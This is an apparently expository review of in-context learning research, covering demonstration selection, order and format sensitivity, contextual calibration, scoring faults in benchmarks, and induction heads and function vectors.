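To get training data, they ran the language model on each training query many times, with a new random set of demonstrations each time, one per label. The share of runs that gave the right answer is the query's success rate. One small network then learned to estimate from the query alone how hard it is. Others, called judges, learned to predict success from a query and a set together. For a new query, the system draws random sets until a judge accepts one or the number of tries runs out. If a query succeeds with a share ρ of random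 sets, the chance that K draws include at least one that works is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ

With ρ = 0.2, ten draws include a working set 89% of the time. The judge still has to recognise it.

Across five classification benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% with no demonstrations, 73.3% with random ones, 74.8% with those that shared the most words with the query, and 77.6% with those selected using the judges. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, with averages rising from 69.8% to 82.9%. Three more elaborate trained selectors averaged less than word matching on both models, and two of them did worse than random choice on Llama.

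Wang and colleagues ran each test query with 1,000 random sets of demonstrations. On two-way film-review sentiment, 94% of queries were answered correctly by Llama with almost any set. On a five-way version of the task, 44% were nearly always right and 38% nearly always wrong, so the choice of set mattered substantially for the remaining 18%. Across both models and all five benchmarks, this middle group ranged from under 1% to 28% of queries. Its size limits what any method can gain by choosing among random sets, though a retrieved set may lead to a correct answer where random sets do not.

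Wen and colleagues start from the nearest examples and make at most one change, either deleting a demonstration or swapping it for another candidate. The text of the demonstrations stays the same. A language model with 1.7 billion weights decides whether to make a change and which one. During training, it received a reward whenever the larger model then answered correctly.

On a question-sorting benchmark with four demonstrations, the editor raised accuracy by 7.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 on Llama 3 8B, while random edits changed it very little. An oracle that used the correct answers to pick the best edit for each query gained 16.8 and 26.0 points. These gains overstate what is achievable, because the standard pool of 16 candidates allows 53 possible edits and some will turn a wrong answer right by luck.

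The editor improved on plain similarity in 46 of 48 classification tests. The gain was largest with one demonstration, where average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 88.1%. The editor made almost no difference on school mathematics problems and slightly lowered accuracy on a harder set of algebra questions. All its training rewards came from Llama 3 8B, but it also helped on three Qwen models. Wang and colleagues caution that selection may not transfer between models in general, since queries that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Judging whether an example is relevant may transfer better than predicting whether a particular model will succeed.

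Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, found that the language model's own activations do not work as a signal for choosing demonstrations, although using them would require no extra network. They scored about 1,000 candidate demonstrations per task by simple statistics of the activations, such as the mean and the largest value, and compared the scores with the accuracy each candidate produced as the only demonstration. The two were at most weakly correlated, no stronger than 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some single demonstrations also pushed accuracy below the zero-shot level, although they came from the benchmark's own training set.

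### Correct demonstrations that do harm

A demonstration is correct if its output is the right one for its input. Whether it is useful is a separate matter, which Qiu and colleagues define by what happens when it is taken away:

usefulness of demonstration i = error rate without i − error rate with i

A demonstration's usefulness is how much it lowers the model's error rate. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of queries without a certain review in its prompt and 8% with it, the review's usefulness is 2 percentage points. If the error rate without the review is 6% instead, its usefulness is −2 points, and the model makes fewer mistakes without it even if its label is right. A label's correctness can be checked from the demonstration alone, but the demonstration's usefulness also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the queries.

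To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues edited film reviews to change their sentiment and corrected the labels to match. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the 32 demonstrations in each prompt with edited versions. The test reviews were unedited. Every demonstration came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the task was clear. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 random runs, for six of the 15 models.

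| Model | Zero-shot | 32 ordinary | 16 edited | 24 edited | 32 edited | 32 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
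| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below their zero-shot accuracy, seven of them by more than five points. Llama 2 7B scored close to chance. The scores of large recent models hardly changed.

The last column is a control in which the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." If the edited reviews lowered scores only by disrupting the prompt, the neutral statements should have lowered them at least as much. In nearly every model, they lowered them much less. One exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower with 8, 16 or 24 neutral statements than with the same number of edited reviews.

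Qiu and colleagues explain that the edited reviews teach the right task but also make negation look like the feature that decides the answer, and a small model may carry that over to reviews with no negation in them. If so, the same demonstrations should help when the test reviews also contain negation. When the researchers edited the test reviews as well, Llama 2 7B scored 48.0% with ordinary demonstrations and 88.7% with edited ones, and Qwen2.5-32B went from 37.3% to 99.2%.

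Ordinary demonstrations can also do harm. On the edited reviews in this second test, 11 of the 15 models did worse with 32 ordinary demonstrations than with none. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 79.1% to 37.3%, well below guessing. Perhaps the ordinary reviews led it to rely on words like "wonderful", which are misleading when the sentence negates them. Matching demonstrations to queries did not help every model. The two smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models got worse as the share of edited demonstrations grew.

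The sentiment test is narrow. Every zero-shot score is a multiple of 1/110, which suggests a test set of only about 110 sentences, and most models already scored near 100% without demonstrations, leaving little room for improvement. The researchers also replaced demonstrations in groups rather than removing them one at a time, so the results show that correct demonstrations can do harm together but don't measure how useful any single one is.

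The effect was smaller on other tasks. Qiu and colleagues gave models eight logic puzzles with written solutions as demonstrations, then added distracting facts to the puzzles and shuffled the premises without changing the solutions. On the hardest puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just under its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5-14B lost about seven points but stayed well above its zero-shot score. There was no clear effect on the easiest puzzles. The newer Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B did slightly better on the hardest puzzles with no demonstrations than with unaltered ones.

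For arithmetic word problems, the researchers added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. They tested only the Llama 2 family, with 16 demonstrations. On the harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the accuracy of the two larger models did not drop. On the simpler problems, the smallest and largest models each lost several points.

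### How many demonstrations

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Dwivedi and Soni tried to find the best number of demonstrations directly by testing five models on AG News, a benchmark in which models sort news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the four categories. F1 combines how many of a category's items the model finds with how often it is right when it names that category. A perfect score is 1.

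| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0 |

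Dwivedi and Soni conclude that no single number of demonstrations suits every model, and that a model's size does not predict its best number. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the best number reported for each model. With 200 test items, each score is uncertain by at least four points in either direction, and the gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are too small to distinguish from chance. A larger sample could easily change the best number for either model.

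The design also puts short prompts at a disadvantage. AG News has four categories, so one, two or three demonstrations cannot show them all, and a model may treat the missing ones as less likely. Dwivedi and Soni also sorted the demonstrations by category in every prompt, so the ones just before the query tended to share a label. The order of demonstrations can change results considerably, as the next section describes. Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark with one demonstration per category in random order, and Llama 3 8B rose from 72.9% to 84.1% and Qwen2.5-7B from 71.5% to 80.4%. The choice and order of the demonstrations may therefore explain the drops in the table as much as their number does.

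The results for Llama 3.3 70B need particular caution. Its score with five demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.79 when the researchers replaced the program that read its answers. They attribute the low score to long-winded replies, and print a sample that ends by naming the category "World". But the original program, which they also print, looks for a category name anywhere in the reply and would have found it. The sample also exceeds their 20-token limit on replies. Something was wrong with the scoring, but their explanation does not establish what. Their advice to report how many replies the scoring program could not read still holds.

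These prompts are all much shorter than a modern context window. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with increasing numbers of demonstrations. Accuracy rose steadily on a dialogue benchmark and on two tasks that rely mostly on knowledge, one of them about dates, but it did not rise on two tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as following seven objects through a series of swaps. All these results are for demonstrations without written solutions. A later section covers worked demonstrations, which behave differently.

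In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues reported gains from much longer prompts. On one task, an artificial classification problem with meaningless labels, models kept improving as the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds and thousands. Meaningless labels favour long prompts. When the model only has to recognise a familiar task, a few examples may be enough, and the rest mainly add cost.

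Choosing demonstrations carefully and including more of them partly substitute for each other. Similarity retrieval helps most when the prompt has room for only one or two examples. As the prompt grows, a random draw from the pool is more likely to include something close to the query, and once the whole pool fits, selection is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues found that retrieval still beat random choice on Natural Questions at 64 demonstrations, but those 64 came from a pool of 79,000. Very long runs of demonstrations can also override behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, which makes them a safety concern.

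### Prompting or fine-tuning on the same examples

A developer with hundreds of labelled examples can put them in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model. A fair comparison of the two methods uses the same model and the same examples, but few early comparisons did. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3, prompted with retrieved demonstrations, with T5, a smaller model fine-tuned on each benchmark's questions. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 41.6% and the best T5 version scored 36.6%, but the gap may reflect GPT-3's size.

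Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They adapted the artificial task of Agarwal and colleagues. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated as a point on a grid. A straight line divides the grid, and points on one side are labeled "Baz" and points on the other "Rud". Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, in the same order both ways. For each number of examples, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

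The two methods reached similar accuracy at a similar pace but made different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to give a new pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. It also leaned towards its own rule of labelling pairs by which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. When the true line was at 30 degrees, the model's answers implied a steeper line, and at 60 degrees, a shallower one. Both tendencies were still detectable after 200 examples of each label. Fine-tuning also did best on lines at convenient angles, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

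The researchers also compared the model's activations in the two conditions. After fine-tuning, the activations had largely collapsed by the middle layers into two groups, one for each label. With the examples in the prompt, they kept much more of the detail that distinguished one pair from another. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well, but their evidence is only a correlation. The experiment covers one family of simple tasks and mostly one medium-sized model. Several newer or larger models did worse than Llama 3 8B when they had to learn the rule from the prompt.

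Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning or fine-tuning generalises better to new kinds of question. According to Confavreux and colleagues, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) that in-context learning can generalise better across a range of tasks, but that fine-tuning catches up under some conditions, such as when the developer adds variations to the training data. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that in-context learning did better on tasks with an implicit pattern, even when fine-tuning had more data. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning did better on other tasks, as it did on the reversed navigation puzzle in the previous section.

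These results suggest that prompting mostly preserves the model's learned behavior, which helps when the new task resembles something in its training and hurts when the task contradicts it. Fine-tuning can change that behavior but may also remove something useful. Retrieved demonstrations are easier to update, because a developer can correct a label or add an example to the pool and have it take effect on the next query, whereas a fine-tuned model needs another round of training.

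## The order and format of demonstrations

The order and format of demonstrations add no information about the task, but in early models, changing either one could reduce accuracy from near the best known score to the level of guessing. Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to both.

### Why order should not matter, and does

Suppose a developer draws four labelled reviews independently from the same source. The order of the draws carries no information about how labels relate to reviews. An ideal learner weighs each possible task t by how well it accounts for the examples:

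P(t | examples) ∝ P(t) × P(example 1 | t) × … × P(example k | t)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the learner reaches the same belief about the task, and the same answer to the query, from all 24 orders of four reviews. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that leading model families violated a condition that exchangeability requires, which is that a learner's predictions should stay the same on average when it fills in missing observations from those predictions.

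A transformer language model processes each demonstration differently depending on its position, because its causal mask hides later tokens. It processes the first demonstration with no others before it and the fourth after three others, so reordering them changes the activations. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a different mask, which lets all the examples attend to one another and makes the next prediction independent of their order. Ordinary language models need the causal mask because they train by predicting each token from the ones before it.

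### Twenty-four orders of four reviews

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four film reviews, two positive and two negative, as demonstrations in all 24 possible orders. They ran each order on GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 175 billion. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. On film reviews, order affected the accuracy of larger models less, but it still affected the largest GPT-3 when the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective. Longer prompts raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

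No order was good in general. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next largest. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues had concluded that order hardly mattered once they retrieved demonstrations by similarity. Part of the disagreement may be because they used the largest GPT-3, which was the model least sensitive to order on most of Lu and colleagues' tasks.

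Most bad orders failed in the same way: the model gave nearly every review the same label. That makes it possible to find good orders without labelled test data. The method has four steps:

1. For each order, the model continues the prompt, which makes it write new reviews with labels.
2. The researchers discard these labels, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews into a "probing set".
3. The model labels the whole probing set once with each order in its prompt.
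4. The researchers compute the entropy of the labels for each order, −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ, where pᵥ is the share of reviews that received label v, and keep the four orders with the highest entropy.

An order that splits the probing set evenly between two labels scores 0.69, and one that splits it 90 to 10 scores 0.33. Across 11 tasks, the selected orders improved on the average order by a relative 13%. On film reviews, a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion weights rose from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the four best orders, chosen using the correct answers, gave 88.9%. The largest GPT-3 did not improve on that task, where its results already varied little between orders. The method relies on good prompts producing varied labels, so it could select poor orders when one label is rare.

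### Three biases

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of this instability to three biases, which they measured mainly on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

- Majority label bias is a tilt towards answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a fact-completion test with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, when only 24.7% should have.
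- Recency bias is a tilt towards answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the majority.
- Common token bias is a tilt towards words that are frequent in the pretraining text. On a balanced test with 14 topics, the model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Recency bias helps explain why order matters. The model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one, but 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed. Majority label bias helps explain why one demonstration can be worse than none. On the 14-topic test, accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only label it had seen.

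The biases mostly shift the probabilities for all queries in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave many negative reviews a probability above 0.5 of being positive. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 increased accuracy to 94%, so the model could already tell the reviews apart. Finding the right cut-off normally requires labelled reviews, and Zhao and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need them.

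### Contextual calibration

Their solution is to run the same prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, in place of the query. Any preference the model then shows must come from the prompt and from its training. Let p be the list of label probabilities for the real query, and p₀ the list for the empty input, each adding up to one. A general correction has the form

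q = softmax(Wp + b)

where W is a table of multipliers, b is a list of numbers to add, and softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The empty input should come out equally probable under every label. Setting b to zero and multiplying each label's probability by 1/p₀ for that label achieves this, because every label of the empty input then scores exactly 1. For a real query, the score of label v is

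p(v) ÷ p₀(v)

and the label with the highest score wins. Suppose the empty input gives 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative, and the query gives 0.7 and 0.3:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Query | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Query ÷ empty input | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Renormalised to add up to one | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The uncorrected answer is positive and the calibrated answer is negative. The model gave "positive" 0.7, but it gives 0.8 to no review at all, so this review has lowered the probability. (Softmax gives 0.35 and 0.65 where simple renormalising gives 0.37 and 0.63, but the winner is always the same.)

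Bayes' rule gives a reason to divide by the label's probability on an empty input. The probability of a label given a review is proportional to the label's prior probability times the probability of the review given the label. The empty-input probability estimates the prior, so dividing by it leaves a score proportional to the probability of the review given the label, which is what channel scoring compares.

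Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%, since there was little bias left to remove. The choice of empty input also matters. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and about 79% with random letters.

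Calibration does not fully remove order sensitivity. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every order of two demonstrations, accuracy rose considerably but still varied widely between orders. Calibration also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it assumes that no label is more likely than another before the input is seen.

### Label words, separators and layout

The format includes the words chosen as labels. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 models on film reviews, using the same template with the labels "positive" and "negative" and then with "good" and "bad". The largest GPT-2 model had an average accuracy of 66.8% with the first pair and 54.5% with the second, but a GPT-2 model with 0.3 billion parameters did better with the second pair, averaging 68.3% against 61.0%. In both models, accuracy varied by roughly as much depending on the demonstrations and their order.

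In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts (capitals, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options) and kept the wording, the demonstrations and their order fixed. Formats might differ in whether they used "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", or in whether a line break or a pair of vertical bars separated the fields. The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

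The median spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, on LLaMA-2 13B. More demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning did not eliminate it. Changing the format could also reverse comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) found similar sensitivity in 21 models. A poor template could reduce even the strongest models to random guessing, and the best template for one model often failed on another from the same family. They suggest combining a model's predictions across several templates.

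Even the single character that separates demonstrations can change a model's score. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, so most lowered its score far less than "?" did. A line break was among the safest choices. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2%.

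### Where the demonstrations go

An instruction-tuned model takes input formatted as a conversation, with special markers separating the messages. A developer can present each demonstration as an earlier exchange, with the input as a user's message and the output as the model's reply, or paste all the demonstrations into one message. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares these layouts for the record of a model's earlier tool use. Separate turns beat a single block by about 6–8% on three Qwen models. This suggests that the layout could matter for demonstrations too, but the comparison doesn't measure that effect.

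Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same block of five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message. Only the end of the user's message comes after the query. Across ten open models, placing the block at the start of the system prompt gave the largest average gain over zero-shot prompting on four classification and multiple-choice tasks. On AG News, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

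Larger models' answers usually changed less when the demonstrations were moved. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of answers from Llama 3 3B and fewer than 10% from Llama 3 70B. The best position also varied with model size, and on school mathematics Llama 3 70B did better with the demonstrations after the query. Cobbina and Zhou give the largest effect on accuracy as 6, 20 and 50 points in different parts of their paper, so the results for particular tasks are a better guide.

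The advantage of early positions may come from reading the input in only one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes networks trained to recall lists. One that read from left to right remembered the start almost perfectly and usually began its recall there, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. Zhao and colleagues' recency bias favors later positions instead, but it concerns the order of labels within the block of demonstrations, not the position of the block.

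The position of the instruction also matters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Putting the instruction and label list before the text, with the request for an answer after it, lowered every model's accuracy on film reviews and AG News by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, where guessing would score about 25%. The same change had little effect on two sets of exam-style reasoning questions. The models may treat a single sentence far from its instruction as text to continue rather than classify, but Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test this explanation.

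### What has changed in newer models

Order matters much less than it did in 2021. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when a set was reordered, compared with 2.3 when it was replaced with another set. That implies a gap of roughly six points between the best and worst of ten orders, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that changing the order could raise a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The prompts are not strictly comparable, since Li and colleagues used at least eight demonstrations and Zhao and colleagues used four in that test.

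The remaining effect of order also appears in commercial models. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models. Good orders were also still specific to their task. The best order on one mathematics benchmark did no better than an average order on another. But a good order is easy to find with about 250 labelled examples to test on. The best of 128 orders on those examples came within 1% of the best possible accuracy on classification. A later section covers order effects among worked demonstrations.

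The label biases have shrunk too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, finds that majority label bias with four demonstrations is weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. Su and colleagues cite work by Bertsch and colleagues (2024) in which models given hundreds of demonstrations became much less sensitive to their order.

The effects of formatting are more mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the average number of accuracy points each model lost to the most damaging change of each kind, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

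| Model | Typos and altered spacing | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Extra symbols around the prompt barely affected the two commercial models, both from 2025, but lowered the smallest Llama's score by more than 20 points. Typos and altered spacing lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as those of the open models. A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the study's six open models in 63% of cases. GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning than this test allowed.

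Results for GPT-5.2 are steadier. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports tests on questions about images in 48 prompt formats. The nano version scored between 57.2% and 61.4%, and the mini version between 67.6% and 71.8%. A range of about four points can hide a small difference between models, but mini beat nano in every format.

Training models to ignore prompt wording has helped only partly. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several methods in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* and found that the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance. Simply giving all the examples in a training batch the same template often worked at least as well as the purpose-built methods.

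### When the fault lies in the scoring

A change of format can lower a model's score without making its answers less accurate. Evaluators usually run a program that extracts the answer from the model's reply, often by searching for a fixed pattern. If a new template leads the model to reply "The answer is (B)" instead of "B", a strict program may count a correct answer as wrong.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models on science exam questions. The models scored between 70.5% and 89.7% with ordinary prompts, but between 9.8% and 19.8% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The scoring program accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, and changing only the program recovered most of the loss. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0%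 when the reply only had to begin with the answer.

The size of the error depends on the model, so it can also distort comparisons between models. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on at most 3.6% of replies from Gemma 3 27B on any of six multiple-choice benchmarks, but on 47.4% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the hardest version of MMLU. Stronger models are also affected. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which used problems from a linguistics olympiad, reading the same replies more carefully raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

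Two checks help separate a scoring fault from a real format effect. An evaluator can score the same saved replies with a second program, so any change must come from the scoring. An evaluator can also compare the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of using written replies, as Sclar and colleagues did for their main results. Unreadable replies therefore cannot explain their spreads, which were even larger when they checked the start of the written reply instead. However, if an application needs the answer in a fixed format, a reply that breaks the format is a real failure, and the evaluator should count it separately from wrong answers.

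### What an evaluator should report

A single accuracy figure for one prompt leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. An evaluator should report:

- the exact template, including the label words, separators, division into turns and positions of the instruction and demonstrations;
- the demonstrations, the number of orders and templates tried, and how the evaluator chose among them, which should not involve the test questions;
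- the mean, lowest and highest scores across those prompts;
- the scoring program and the share of replies it could not read.

Suppose model A averages 84% over 20 prompts, with scores from 71% to 90%, and model B averages 82%, with scores from 80% to 84%. A test with one prompt could rank either model first. Someone who can tune the prompt might choose A, while someone whose users write their own prompts might choose B. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts, so the number of prompts matters.

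Testing many prompts costs more, but evaluators don't have to run each one on the full benchmark. Sclar and colleagues use half their budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. They test formats on small batches of questions, then give more questions to the formats that look best or worst. Testing 320 formats this way with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average.

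## The circuits inside the model that use demonstrations

A demonstration can change the answer to a query only through the model's attention heads. The heads that produce a particular behaviour, together with the connections between them, are called a circuit. Researchers look for circuits with two kinds of experiment. In ablation, they switch off chosen heads while the model runs and measure what it can no longer do. In patching, they record an activation in one run and copy it into another to see whether the second run then shows the same behaviour.

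### Induction heads

The simplest such circuit continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a novel contains "Mrs Dursley" and, later, "Mrs" again. If A stands for "Mrs" and B for the token after it, the text so far is A B … A, and the circuit makes B more probable as the next token. It needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from every token to the one after it. The activations at B now carry a mark that its predecessor was A.
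2. In a later layer, at the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at B matches, so B receives most of the head's attention.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B.

The second head uses the first head's output, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit. The steps work for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and looking for heads that behave this way.

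In the film-review prompts, the last token is the colon after "Sentiment". "Positive" or "Negative" follows each earlier colon, so an induction head at the last colon attends to the demonstrated labels and makes them more likely outputs, but this does not determine which label fits the query. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also have induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head could favour the label of a demonstration that resembles the query.

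The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. One-layer models never improved much, but they did when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit. The same change made deeper models improve earlier. Induction heads also made some predictions worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage from *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

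The causal evidence covers only small models. In those built from attention heads alone, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in predictions between early and late tokens. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models. The evidence there is that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and that the large models resemble the small ones. The researchers acknowledge that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers.

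Experiments on tiny models trained for a single task are consistent with this account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the network first guessed between the two labels in its prompt, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer with 19 adjustable quantities. Training only the three that together make an induction head reproduced the drop in loss. However, copying can solve these tasks, but not one like "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", because the answer does not appear in the prompt.

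### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry a compact signal for the demonstrated task, which they call a function vector. For antonyms, they extract and insert it as follows:

1. They collect prompts with antonym demonstrations that the model completes correctly. For each head, they record the output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
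2. They shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might precede "small". The model can no longer infer the task from the pairs.
3. They run a shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by its antonym average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

   score = P("dirty" | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | shuffled prompt)

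4. They average each head's score over many tasks and keep the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J they kept 10 of 448.
5. They add up the antonym averages of those heads. The sum is the antonym function vector.
6. They run a prompt that has no demonstrations and add the vector to the activations at its last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation. It counts only queries that the model answers correctly with ten ordinary demonstrations.

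| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion weights | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Inserting the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow rather than performing the task itself.

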